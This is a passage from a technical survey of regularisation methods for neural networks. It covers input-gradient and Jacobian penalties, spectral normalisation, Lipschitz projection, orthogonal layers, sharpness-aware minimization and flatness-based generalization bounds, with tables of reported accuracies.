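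Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, counts how often a training step applies a layer's linear map or its transpose. For a network with $k$ layers, the count is $2k-1$ without the input-gradient penalty and $4k-1$ with it, so the penalty roughly doubles the work.

The method penalises $G_n(f)^2$, the squared gradient norm over the sample. For the cross-entropy loss, Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, write the gradient as

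$$\nabla_x\ell=J^\top(p-y),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the class scores, $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities, and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. As the network grows confident in the correct labels, $p-y$ approaches zero, and the penalty can vanish while $J$ stays large. Doubling the weights of the logistic model in the first section had this effect at the well-classified point.

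In ReLU networks the input gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, so the penalty is a discontinuous function of the weights. Varga and colleagues saw no training problems from this. Etmann's explanation is that averaging over a batch smooths out the jumps.

### Penalising the Jacobian

A penalty on $J$ itself does not fade as the network becomes confident. The usual choice is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared gradient norms of the $C$ class scores. Its average over the training inputs is the sample version of geometric complexity. Computing the penalty exactly requires a separate backward pass for each class. By Etmann's count, the penalty takes 145 linear operations for a network with five layers and ten classes, compared with 9 for an ordinary training step. A method for ReLU networks merges some of the passes and reduces the penalty's count to 109.

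Random projection avoids most of this work. If $v$ is a random unit vector with $C$ entries, then $\mathbb{E}\,vv^\top=I/C$, and so

$$\|J\|_F^2=C\;\mathbb{E}\,\|J^\top v\|^2 .$$

The vector $J^\top v$ is the gradient of the weighted sum of scores $v\cdot h(x)$, so one backward pass computes it. Varga and colleagues used this estimate, and Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida worked out its accuracy in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019). For a single projection, the variance divided by the squared mean is at most $2(C-1)/(C+2)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. For ten classes this bound is 1.5, so averaging over a mini-batch of 100 similar examples leaves a relative error of about 12%. Training took about 1.3 times as long for a small network on MNIST and about twice as long for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

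Amjad, Lyu and Rodrigues, in *Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, penalise the spectral norm of $J$ instead. This norm is the network's local Lipschitz constant at the training input. They estimate it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $J$ and $J^\top$, without forming the matrix. Their generalization bound contains the largest spectral norm over the convex hull of all possible inputs, but the penalty applies only at the training inputs.

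Functions that are flat at the data and steep in between, like those in the last section, would escape all these penalties. Varga and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds such functions. They fitted a network to 100 noisy samples of $\sin(5x)$ and penalised its slope at those points. The penalty also made the fitted curve smoother between the points, and at the best penalty weight the mean squared error fell from 0.000166 to 0.000016. The network could represent steps, because it could fit a version of the data in which every point had a close neighbour with the same label. Varga and colleagues conclude that training avoids the harmful solutions. The result is encouraging, but a curve in one dimension leaves much less room between training points than images do.

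### Penalising or normalising spectral norms

Penalising the weight matrices can limit the slope at every input. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add $\frac\lambda2\sum s_i^2$ to the loss, where $s_i$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$. They estimate $s_i$ by power iteration. Each iteration multiplies a vector $v$ by $W_i$ to get $u$, takes $\|u\|/\|v\|$ as the estimate, and then multiplies $u$ by $W_i^\top$ to get the next $v$. (The printed procedure takes the ratio after updating $v$, which would give $1/s_i$.) The weights change little between training steps, so one iteration per step is enough if $v$ is kept from the previous step. For a fully connected layer and a mini-batch of 64, this adds one or two percent to the computation.

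Miyato and colleagues later turned the penalty into a constraint called spectral normalisation. They developed it for the discriminator of a generative adversarial network, the part that learns to tell real data from generated data. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix $W_i$ by its spectral norm $s_i$, so that every layer has a spectral norm of 1. An earlier method for such networks clips each weight to a fixed range. *MaxGain* (2018) points out that this keeps the Lipschitz constant finite but leaves its value unknown.

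Power iteration never overestimates the norm, because $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$ cannot exceed it. The true norm after normalisation is therefore at least 1, and it exceeds 1 by more when the two largest singular values are close together.

Convolutional layers introduce a bigger error. Both methods reshape the filters into a matrix $U$ with one row per output channel, but $U$ is not the matrix the layer applies to the whole image. For a single $3\times3$ filter of ones, $U$ has spectral norm 3, but away from the borders the layer multiplies a constant image by 9. In general, each pixel belongs to at most $r^2$ patches when the filters are $r\times r$, so the layer's norm is at most $r$ times that of $U$. For sixteen layers of $3\times3$ filters, the bound on the product of the norms could be too small by a factor of $3^{16}$, about 43 million.

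### Projecting the weights after each step

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, correct this error by running power iteration with the convolution itself and its transpose. After every weight update they apply

$$W\leftarrow\frac{W}{\max(1,\|W\|/\lambda)},$$

which leaves a matrix alone unless its norm exceeds $\lambda$. A network with $k$ weight layers and ReLU activations then has Lipschitz constant at most $\lambda^k$. Batch normalisation multiplies each unit by a learned scale divided by a standard deviation, so it needs the same projection. A residual block adds its input to its output, and its constant is at most 1 plus that of the layers inside.

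The norm can also be the $\ell_1$ operator norm, which is the largest absolute column sum, or the $\ell_\infty$ operator norm, which is the largest absolute row sum. Both can be computed exactly in one pass over the weights, so the guarantee has no estimation error.

The $\ell_\infty$ version has another advantage that Gouk and colleagues do not mention. A row sum is the total absolute weight entering one unit, and one of the peeling bounds of Golowich and colleagues depends on this quantity but not on the width. For a fully connected ReLU network with one output, five layers, no biases, and 3,072 inputs between $-1$ and 1, the bound limits the Rademacher complexity at 50,000 examples to 0.034 if $\lambda=1$. If $\lambda=5$, the limit is 105, which is too large to be useful. The $\ell_2$ projection controls only the product of spectral norms, and models with a product of 1 can still memorise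 their training sample.

### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix preserves Euclidean length, so a layer with such a matrix has Lipschitz constant exactly 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to train one. The Cayley transform takes any square matrix $A$, forms $B=A-A^\top$, and returns

$$\big(I+\tfrac12B\big)\big(I-\tfrac12B\big)^{-1},$$

which is always orthogonal. Training can then adjust $A$ freely. The transform cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of $-1$. The matrix exponential of $B$ produces every rotation, including those with this eigenvalue, but it also misses the orthogonal matrices with determinant $-1$, such as reflections. The inverse takes time proportional to the cube of the width, which can dominate training when the layer is much wider than the mini-batch.

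Björck's method instead repeats the step $W\leftarrow W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^\top W)\big)$, which changes each singular value $s$ to $1.5s-0.5s^3$. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. For $s$ between 0 and $\sqrt3$ the result never exceeds 1, so stopping early makes the layer contract slightly but keeps its Lipschitz constant at most 1, whereas stopping power iteration early can leave the constant above 1.

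Orthogonal layers keep the product of spectral norms at 1, but they give Bartlett and colleagues' correction factor its largest possible value.

| Method | What it limits | Extra work per step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation | Gradient norm of the loss at training inputs | About as much again | None |
| Jacobian penalty, random projection | Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at training inputs | 30% to 100% measured | None |
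| Spectral-norm penalty | Spectral norm of each layer | Very little | None, because the norms can still grow |
| Spectral normalisation | Spectral norm of each layer, set to 1 | Very little | Approximate |
| Projection, $\ell_2$ | Spectral norm of each layer, at most $\lambda$ | Little | Approximate |
| Projection, $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ | Column or row sums, at most $\lambda$ | Very little | Exact, in that norm |
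| Orthogonal layers | All singular values, set to 1 | Grows with the cube of the width | Exact with the Cayley transform |

### Test accuracy with gradient penalties

Varga and colleagues focused on small training sets. In the table below, each accuracy for 2,000 examples is an average over ten random training sets.

| Data | Training examples | No penalty | Double backpropagation | Random projection |
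|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, with dropout | 2,000 | 97.29% | 97.98% | 97.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 55.63% | 57.45% | 59.24% |
| CIFAR-10, with augmentation | 50,000 | 93.71% | 94.14% | 93.74% |

On MNIST, double backpropagation removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. The gains on the full CIFAR-10 set are less certain, because each figure comes from one run, using whichever of seven penalty weights gave the highest test accuracy.

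Hoffman and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Jacobian penalty.

| Data | Training examples | No regularisation | Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 76.8% | 75.4% |

The loss in accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 set may come from a poor choice of penalty weight, since the value from MNIST was reused without tuning. Even so, the penalty reduced the Jacobian norm from 115 to 4 without improving accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the norm to 184 and gave the best accuracy, 80.7%. The paper was mainly about robustness to noise and adversarial changes, where the penalty helped much more.

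Amjad and colleagues report that, in image denoising, their spectral penalty beats weight decay by 1.7 decibels with 40 training images. With 400 images, weight decay is ahead by 0.2 decibels, although the spectral penalty still scores slightly higher on structural similarity.

### Test accuracy with constrained layers

Yoshida and Miyato compared their penalty with weight decay on four combinations of network and data, using mini-batches of 64 and 4,096. Large mini-batches make parallel training easier but often hurt generalization. The generalization gap in their results is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

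| Network and data | Mini-batch | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, spectral | Gap, weight decay | Gap, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 90.4% | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8% | 86.3% | 88.5% | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6% | 67.2% | 66.9% | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7% | 61.8% | 64.0% | 11.9 | 9.0 |
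| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 70.9% | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9% | 67.1% | 69.7% | 11.1 | 5.1 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 68.9% | 69.7% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The spectral penalty was the most accurate method in every case with large mini-batches, while with small ones it and weight decay were each the most accurate in two cases. Yoshida and Miyato say their method had the smallest generalization gap except on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. However, weight decay also had a smaller gap for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with small mini-batches. The penalty used the reshaped filters, so these results do not show what a penalty on the true norms would do.

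Gouk and colleagues obtained their largest gains by combining projection with batch normalisation. Here are their accuracies for the $\ell_2$ projection.

| Network and data | Neither | Projection | Batch normalisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 88.39% | 88.98% | 90.45% | 93.25% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 56.14% | 57.51% | 64.17% | 70.19% |
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 91.49% | 91.64% | 91.30% | 92.36% |
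| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | – | – | 95.33% | 95.64% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 78.30% | 78.98% |

No norm was consistently best. On CIFAR-100, for instance, the $\ell_\infty$ projection gave the Wide ResNet 79.06%.

A smaller Lipschitz constant may not be the only reason for the six-point gain on CIFAR-100. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights before it, so shrinking those weights leaves the network's output almost unchanged but makes each later update relatively larger. Gouk and colleagues mention that weight decay affects the learning rate in this way. Projection could do the same, and they do not test this effect separately from that of the smaller Lipschitz constant.

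More recent theory looks at how ordinary training affects the Lipschitz constant. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (Sung, Kratsios and Forman, 2025) proves that a learning rate that eventually decays exponentially keeps the constant of a two-layer network small, because it limits how far the weights can travel. For large samples, the bound on the constant is of the order of the network's width. The paper's generalization bound has the slow rate $n^{-1/d}$, the same as for the class of all Lipschitz functions. In the paper's small experiments, a constant learning rate gave similarly smooth networks, so the decay may not be necessary.

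*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) studies how regularisers change the weight updates of two-layer networks. A Jacobian penalty can strengthen the part of the update that follows the direction in which the data vary most. Adding noise to the inputs, which people often treat as a substitute for the penalty, can instead strengthen the part that follows the prediction errors.

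### What a tight constraint costs

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can label every training example correctly and still have a high loss. Take two training inputs at distance $D$, with different labels, and a network whose vector of scores has Lipschitz constant $L$. Between the two inputs, the difference between the scores of the two classes changes by at most $\sqrt2\,LD$, so the two margins average at most $LD/\sqrt2$. The cross-entropy loss at margin $m$ is at least $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is convex and decreasing. The average loss on the two examples is therefore at least

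$$\log\big(1+e^{-LD/\sqrt2}\big).$$

For $LD=1$ this is 0.40, not far below the 0.69 for random guessing between two classes. Training then keeps adjusting the network to fit examples it already classifies correctly, which worsens its fit to harder ones.

Multiplying all scores by a constant before computing the loss removes this floor without changing any prediction. This multiplies the Lipschitz constant by the same factor but doesn't change margin bounds, just as doubling the last layer didn't change the spectral bound. A limit on $L$ is therefore tight or loose only relative to the scale of the loss.

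Lipschitz constraints can also prevent ReLU networks from fitting functions that satisfy the same Lipschitz bound. Gouk and colleagues fitted networks to 1,000 samples of $\sin x+\tfrac15\cos19x$, hoping that a suitable $\lambda$ would keep the slow wave and ignore the fast one. Some values did, but at $\lambda=1$ the networks could not follow even the slow wave, although $\sin x$ has Lipschitz constant 1. The constraint itself explains this failure, although Gouk and colleagues suggest that the optimisation was at fault.

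In a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, with weights $w_i$ into the hidden units and $v_i$ out of them, the slope at any point is the sum of $v_iw_i$ over the active units. The slopes at two points differ only through units that are active at one point and not the other, so they differ by at most $\sum|v_iw_i|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the product $P$ of the two layers' spectral norms. The slope of $\sin x$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$, and matching both extremes requires $P\ge2$. In deeper ReLU networks with $P=1$, such as those in the experiment, a slope of $1$ at one point still rules out a slope of $-1$ at another. An activation such as the absolute value, which has slope $1$ or $-1$ everywhere except at zero, does not have this limitation.

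Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to constrain. Their attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, weighting each one in proportion to the exponential of its dot product with the vector being replaced. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with the first token at 0 and the other two at $a$ and $-a$. The derivative of the first token's output with respect to its own input is $(1+2a^2)/3$, which is 67 for $a=10$ and 6,667 for $a=100$. Standard attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded.

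Residual connections also increase the Lipschitz bound. A transformer with 12 layers has 24 residual blocks. Even if the layers inside each block have Lipschitz constant 1, adding the input back gives each block a bound of 2 and the whole network a bound of $2^{24}$, about 17 million. Replacing each sum with a weighted average of the block's input and its layers' output reduces the network's bound to 1, but it also limits how much each block can change its input. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, Newhouse and colleagues (2025) train transformers under such constraints and find that tight bounds reduce accuracy.

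### Choosing the penalty weight

The theory does prescribe a penalty weight. Suppose that, with high probability, every model in the class satisfies

$$\text{true risk}\;\le\;\text{empirical risk}+\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\,V(f)+\text{remainder},$$

where $V(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant or the gradient norm and the remainder is the same for all models. The model with the smallest bound is then the one that minimises the empirical risk plus $\rho V(f)$ with $\rho=c/\sqrt n$. Four times as many examples halve the weight.

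Most methods penalise the squared gradient norm, because its average over a mini-batch is an unbiased estimate of its average over the sample. The penalty $\lambda G_n(f)^2$ pulls on the weights as strongly as $\rho\,G_n(f)$ does when

$$\lambda=\frac{\rho}{2\,G_n(f)} .$$

For 2,000 examples and the constants from the single-function example, $\rho$ is 0.055. The matching $\lambda$ is 0.027 if the trained network has a gradient norm of 1, and 27 if the norm is 0.001. The right weight $\lambda$ therefore depends on how well the trained network fits the data. Varga and colleagues found that double backpropagation is sensitive to its weight, and suspect this is because the penalty vanishes as the fit improves. With 2,000 examples, their best weight was 50 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10.

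The size of the gradient penalty also depends on the input scale and on whether the loss is averaged before differentiating. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 divides the gradient by 255 and its square by about 65,000. Averaging the loss over a mini-batch of 50 before differentiating makes every squared gradient 2,500 times smaller. Penalty weights from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

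The constants in the bounds are also too large to use directly as penalty coefficients. For a linear logistic model with inputs in the unit ball, the empirical risk falls by at most $\tfrac12$ per unit of weight norm, so any penalty coefficient $\rho\ge\tfrac12$ makes zero weights optimal. For 3,072 weights and 10,000 examples, the covering argument gave a coefficient of 2.66, so training with that penalty would produce a model whose output doesn't depend on its input. The slicing argument gave 0.107, which allows nonzero weights only if the average of the label times the input has length above 0.21.

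Experiments have neither confirmed nor contradicted that the best penalty weight shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. At that rate, going from 2,000 to 50,000 examples should divide the weight by five. On CIFAR-10, Varga and colleagues' best weight for double backpropagation fell from 1 to 0.01, but training on the larger set also used data augmentation, and weights from 0.0003 to 0.01 all gave accuracies between 93.9% and 94.1%. Layer constraints are sensitive to small changes in $\lambda$, the bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant, because the bounds multiply across layers. With 19 layers, $\lambda=1.1$ allows the network a Lipschitz constant of about 6, while $\lambda=1.5$ allows about 2,200.

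Practitioners therefore train with several penalty weights and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. Varga and colleagues tried 14 weights for double backpropagation and chose among them using 10,000 held-out MNIST images. The bound for finite sets of models in the first section implies that, with 95% probability, all 14 models' held-out error rates are within 1.8 percentage points of their true error rates.

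## Penalising the gradient with respect to the weights

The penalties of the last section limit how fast a model or its loss changes with the input. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, penalise the gradient with respect to the weights instead. They minimise

$$L_S(\theta)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta)\|,$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights and $L_S$ is the average training loss. The norm is that of the average gradient, not the average of the norms for single examples. The aim is to reach a flat minimum, meaning a region of weights where the training loss stays low. None of the earlier bounds contains this norm, so the method needs some other justification.

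### The update, and sharpness-aware minimization

Let $v$ be the unit vector along the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalty is $\lambda\,\nabla^2L_S\,v$, where $\nabla^2L_S$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For ten million weights the Hessian has $10^{14}$ entries, but the update needs only its product with $v$. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes along $v$, so a small step of length $r$ gives

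$$\nabla^2L_S(\theta)\,v\approx\frac{\nabla L_S(\theta+rv)-\nabla L_S(\theta)}{r}.$$

Adding $\lambda$ times this to the ordinary gradient gives the direction of the update,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_S(\theta)+\alpha\,\nabla L_S(\theta+rv),\qquad \alpha=\frac\lambda r .$$

Each step therefore computes two gradients, one at the current weights and one a distance $r$ uphill.

With $\alpha=1$ only the uphill gradient remains, and the method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. SAM starts from a different objective, the highest training loss within distance $\rho$ of the weights. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) connect this objective to the gradient penalty in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*. To first order, the highest loss is $L_S(\theta)+\rho\|\nabla L_S(\theta)\|$, attained at $\theta+\rho v$.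 SAM uses the gradient at that point, ignoring that the point depends on $\theta$. For small $\rho$, it is therefore the penalty method with $\lambda=r=\rho$.

Ordinary gradient descent already includes a weak form of the penalty. With a small learning rate $\eta$, it approximately follows the path that infinitely small steps would take on $L_S+\frac\eta4\|\nabla L_S\|^2$.

### Accuracy

Zhao and colleagues first tuned $r$ for SAM and then searched over $\alpha$, finding that the best values were around 0.7 or 0.8. These are their test error rates from 2022, with basic data augmentation. ImageNet is a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

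| Network and data | Ordinary training | SAM | Penalty with tuned $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 5.74% | 5.24% | 4.88% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.53% | 2.78% | 2.52% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 18.99% | 16.53% | 16.02% |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 15.92% | 15.33% | 14.75% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.64% | 23.16% | 22.87% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 21.97% | 21.02% | 20.53% |

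SAM accounts for most of the improvement in most rows, and the tuned version had the advantage of an extra search. VGG16 without batch normalisation often failed to train under SAM. On CIFAR-100 with stronger augmentation, ordinary training did slightly better than either method.

*Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (Lee, 2024) reduces the computation by penalising only the few layers with the largest gradient norms. These layers are mostly near the output, so the extra backward pass can stop early.

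| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, all layers | Accuracy, chosen layers | Speed, all layers | Speed, chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.96% | 92.64% | 92.81% (4 layers) | 70% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.41% | 80.83% | 81.25% (4 layers) | 61% | 83% |
| Oxford Flowers | 69.82% | 74.77% | 75.56% (2 layers) | 67% | 77% |

Speeds are relative to ordinary training. Choosing the layers with the smallest gradient norms instead gave much smaller gains, and none on CIFAR-10.

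### The part of the Hessian that matters

The way we compute the Hessian product affects the result. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that finite differences are cheaper than double backpropagation and also generalise better. Dauphin and colleagues' experiments suggest a reason. For one example with network outputs $z$ and weight Jacobian $J=\nabla_\theta z$, the Hessian of the loss is

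$$J^\top(\nabla_z^2\ell)\,J+\sum_k\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_k}\,\nabla_\theta^2z_k .$$

The Gauss–Newton part, $J^\top(\nabla_z^2\ell)J$, treats the network as linear in its weights. The sum accounts for the network's nonlinearity, and many of its terms contain the second derivative of the activation. Software sets this derivative to zero everywhere for the ReLU, but not for the GELU, a similar but smooth activation.

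On ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained without a penalty reached 76.8% accuracy with either GELU or ReLU activations. With an exactly differentiated penalty, accuracy rose for the GELU up to $\lambda=0.1$ and fell for the ReLU over a similar range. Dauphin and colleagues then changed only the second derivative that the software uses. Giving the ReLU's second derivative a smooth bump near zero brought its accuracy almost level with the GELU's, while setting the GELU's second derivative to zero made it about as bad as the ReLU. SAM worked with both activations. Its finite step can cross the points where ReLU units switch on or off, so it reflects changes in slope that a derivative at a single point does not.

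The nonlinear part of the Hessian seems to help by changing the direction of the updates, not by being minimised. Penalising the trace of the Gauss–Newton part alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, whereas penalising the trace of the whole Hessian helped little.

### The gradient is zero at every minimum

Zhao and colleagues justify the penalty by appealing to the Lipschitz constant of the training loss with respect to the weights. As the neighbourhood of $\theta$ shrinks, the constant over that neighbourhood approaches $\|\nabla L_S(\theta)\|$. But at an exact minimum the gradient is zero, however steeply the loss rises nearby. If a network that has memorised random labels and one that has learned the correct rule both minimise the training loss, both have a penalty of zero, so we cannot use the norm at a minimum to determine which generalises better.

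The experiments are consistent with this. When Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ above 1, the gradient norm fell almost to zero, but the final test errors still differed between runs. In Lee's experiments, the penalised networks were more accurate than ordinary ones but had larger gradient norms after the learning rate dropped.

SAM's original objective can distinguish sharp minima from flat ones. For the loss $\frac12a\theta^2$, the highest value within distance $\rho$ of the minimum is $\frac12a\rho^2$, which grows with the curvature $a$. The first-order approximation drops this second-order term. But mini-batch noise keeps the weights away from the exact minimum during training. At a given distance $s$ from the minimum, the gradient has norm $as$, so the penalty is still larger near a sharp minimum than near a flat one.

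### Bounds from flatness around the solution

PAC-Bayesian bounds use the loss in a region around the trained weights. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) gives a standard version for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{average true risk}\;\le\;\text{average training loss}+\sqrt{\frac{H+\log(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}},$$

where both averages are over random weights and $H$ is the relative entropy from the earlier PAC-Bayesian proof. We again add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the trained weights $\theta$, but now centre the prior on the initial weights, at distance $D$ from $\theta$. Then $H=D^2/(2\sigma^2)$. At a minimum the first-order effect of the noise is zero, and to second order

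$$\text{average training loss}\approx L_S(\theta)+\tfrac12\sigma^2T,\qquad T=\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L_S(\theta).$$

More noise lowers the relative entropy but raises the training loss, and the best compromise depends on the curvature. Ignoring the confidence term, it adds about

$$3\left(\frac{T\,D^2}{32\,n}\right)^{1/3}$$

to the training loss. With $D=10$ and $n=50{,}000$, this is 0.26 for $T=10$ and a useless 1.2 for $T=1{,}000$. Choosing $\sigma$ after training costs little. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) searches fewer than 20,000 fixed values, which adds about 10 to a relative entropy that is nearly 3,000 in the flatter case.

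This bound depends on the curvature at the minimum and the distance from the initial weights, but not on the gradient norm of the training loss. It differs from Adi and colleagues' PAC-Bayesian bound, which uses gradients with respect to the input. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) notes that a guarantee for the trained network itself needs a further step.

### Bounds from flatness along the path

Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, avoid added noise by using the random initialization. Suppose training follows the gradient of $L_S$ in infinitely small steps for a fixed time $t$, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_t$. If $p_0$ is the density of the initial weights and losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the generalization gap is at most

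$$\sqrt{\frac1{2n}\Big(\log\frac{p_0(\theta_0)}{p_0(\theta_t)}+\int_0^t\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L_S(\theta_u)\,du+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\Big)} .$$

The integral measures how strongly training draws together paths that start near each other. Where the loss curves upwards, the paths converge and the density of possible weights rises, which increases its relative entropy with respect to the initial distribution.

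The weight gradient does appear in this bound, but not in a way that supports the penalty. Clerico and colleagues rewrite the integral as

$$\log\frac{\|\nabla L_S(\theta_0)\|}{\|\nabla L_S(\theta_t)\|}$$

plus a term for the convergence of neighbouring paths. A smaller final gradient makes the logarithm larger. For the one-weight loss $\frac12a\theta^2$, the logarithm is the whole integral and equals $at$, so the bound grows without limit as training approaches the minimum. Reducing the gradient by a factor of 1,000 adds only 6.9 to the integral for one weight, but with $m$ weights of equal curvature it adds $6.9m$.

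Information-theoretic bounds replace relative entropy with the mutual information between the training sample and the learned weights. Mutual information can be infinite for stochastic gradient descent, so the proofs perturb the weights with imaginary noise and include the resulting change in loss in the bound. In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier bound of this kind rose as the mini-batches became smaller, while the actual gap of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell. They let the perturbation depend on the whole training run and made it larger in flat directions. The new bound changes with batch size as the measured gap does, and is only slightly above it.

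Most of the bound's numerical value comes from a term that depends heavily on the gradient of the true risk, which need not be zero at a minimum of the training loss. Peng and colleagues estimate this gradient from held-out examples. Anyone who has such examples can also estimate the true risk directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining generalization than for certifying it.

### From weight gradients to input gradients

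There is also a direct link to the input gradients in earlier sections. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that the first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix $W_1$. Write the model as $h(x)=g(W_1x)$ with one output, and let $a$ be the gradient of $g$ at $W_1x$. Then

$$\nabla_{W_1}h=a\,x^\top,\qquad \nabla_xh=W_1^\top a .$$

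The weight gradient has Frobenius norm $\|a\|\,\|x\|$. The input gradient has length at most $s_1\|a\|$, where $s_1$ is the spectral norm of $W_1$. Hence, for any nonzero input,

$$\|\nabla_xh(x)\|\;\le\;\frac{s_1}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}h(x)\|_F .$$

The same proof works for the loss on one example. In the logistic model of the first section, $s_1=5$ and both inputs have length 1, so multiplying the weight gradients, 0.018 and 0.982, by 5 gives exactly the input gradients, 0.090 and 4.91.

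If the first layer has biases, their gradient is $a$. Including it in the gradient norm replaces $\|x\|$ with $\sqrt{1+\|x\|^2}$, so small inputs no longer make the bound grow without limit.

The inequality requires every entry of $W_1$ to be a separate weight. Ma and Ying include convolutional networks, but a convolutional filter applies the same weight at many positions, and the gradient contributions from those positions can cancel. For example, $h(x)=wx_1-wx_2$ applies the same weight $w$ to two pixels. At $x=(1,1)$ its weight gradient is zero, but its input gradient is $(w,-w)$.

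### When the link is useful

The link is most useful for squared loss and a network that fits every training example exactly. The nonlinear part of the Hessian then vanishes. With the loss $\frac12(h(x)-y)^2$, the trace $T$ is the average squared norm of $\nabla_\theta h$ over the sample, and so

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_xh(x_i)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{s_1^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\;T .$$

A flat minimum therefore has small input gradients at the training points, provided that $s_1$ is moderate and no input is close to zero.

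The learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $b$ can in turn limit $T$. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) shows that $T\le2b/\eta$ at minima where one step of stochastic gradient descent does not, on average, increase the squared length of any small displacement. For $b=20$ and $\eta=0.1$, the bound is 400. If the inputs have length at least 10 and $s_1=2.27$, the value Ma and Ying measured late in training on Fashion-MNIST, the root-mean-square input gradient is then at most 4.5.

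The link does not justify the penalty on $\|\nabla L_S\|$, because gradients of different examples can cancel in the average. For the model $h(x)=5x$ and two examples with input 1 and labels 4 and 6, the weight gradients of the loss are 1 and $-1$, so the penalty is zero, but the input gradients are 5 and $-5$. If the network fits every example exactly, the weight and input gradients of the loss are all zero, and the inequality for the loss gives no information about the slope of the model.

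Rescaling can also make the flatness bound very loose. Multiplying the first layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next layer by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but $s_1^2$ grows by a factor of 100, and so does the next layer's contribution to $T$, so their product grows 10,000-fold. Miyagawa avoids this with a measure of flatness that such rescaling doesn't change, but the resulting inequality contains another constant relating the first-layer gradient to the new measure. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, point out that the factor in front of $T$ varies so much that the bound can rise or fall as $T$ grows. They obtain more stable bounds by including all the linear layers.

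For cross-entropy, flatness can mislead even without rescaling between layers, because the Hessian can shrink as the model grows more confident, just as the input gradient of the loss does.

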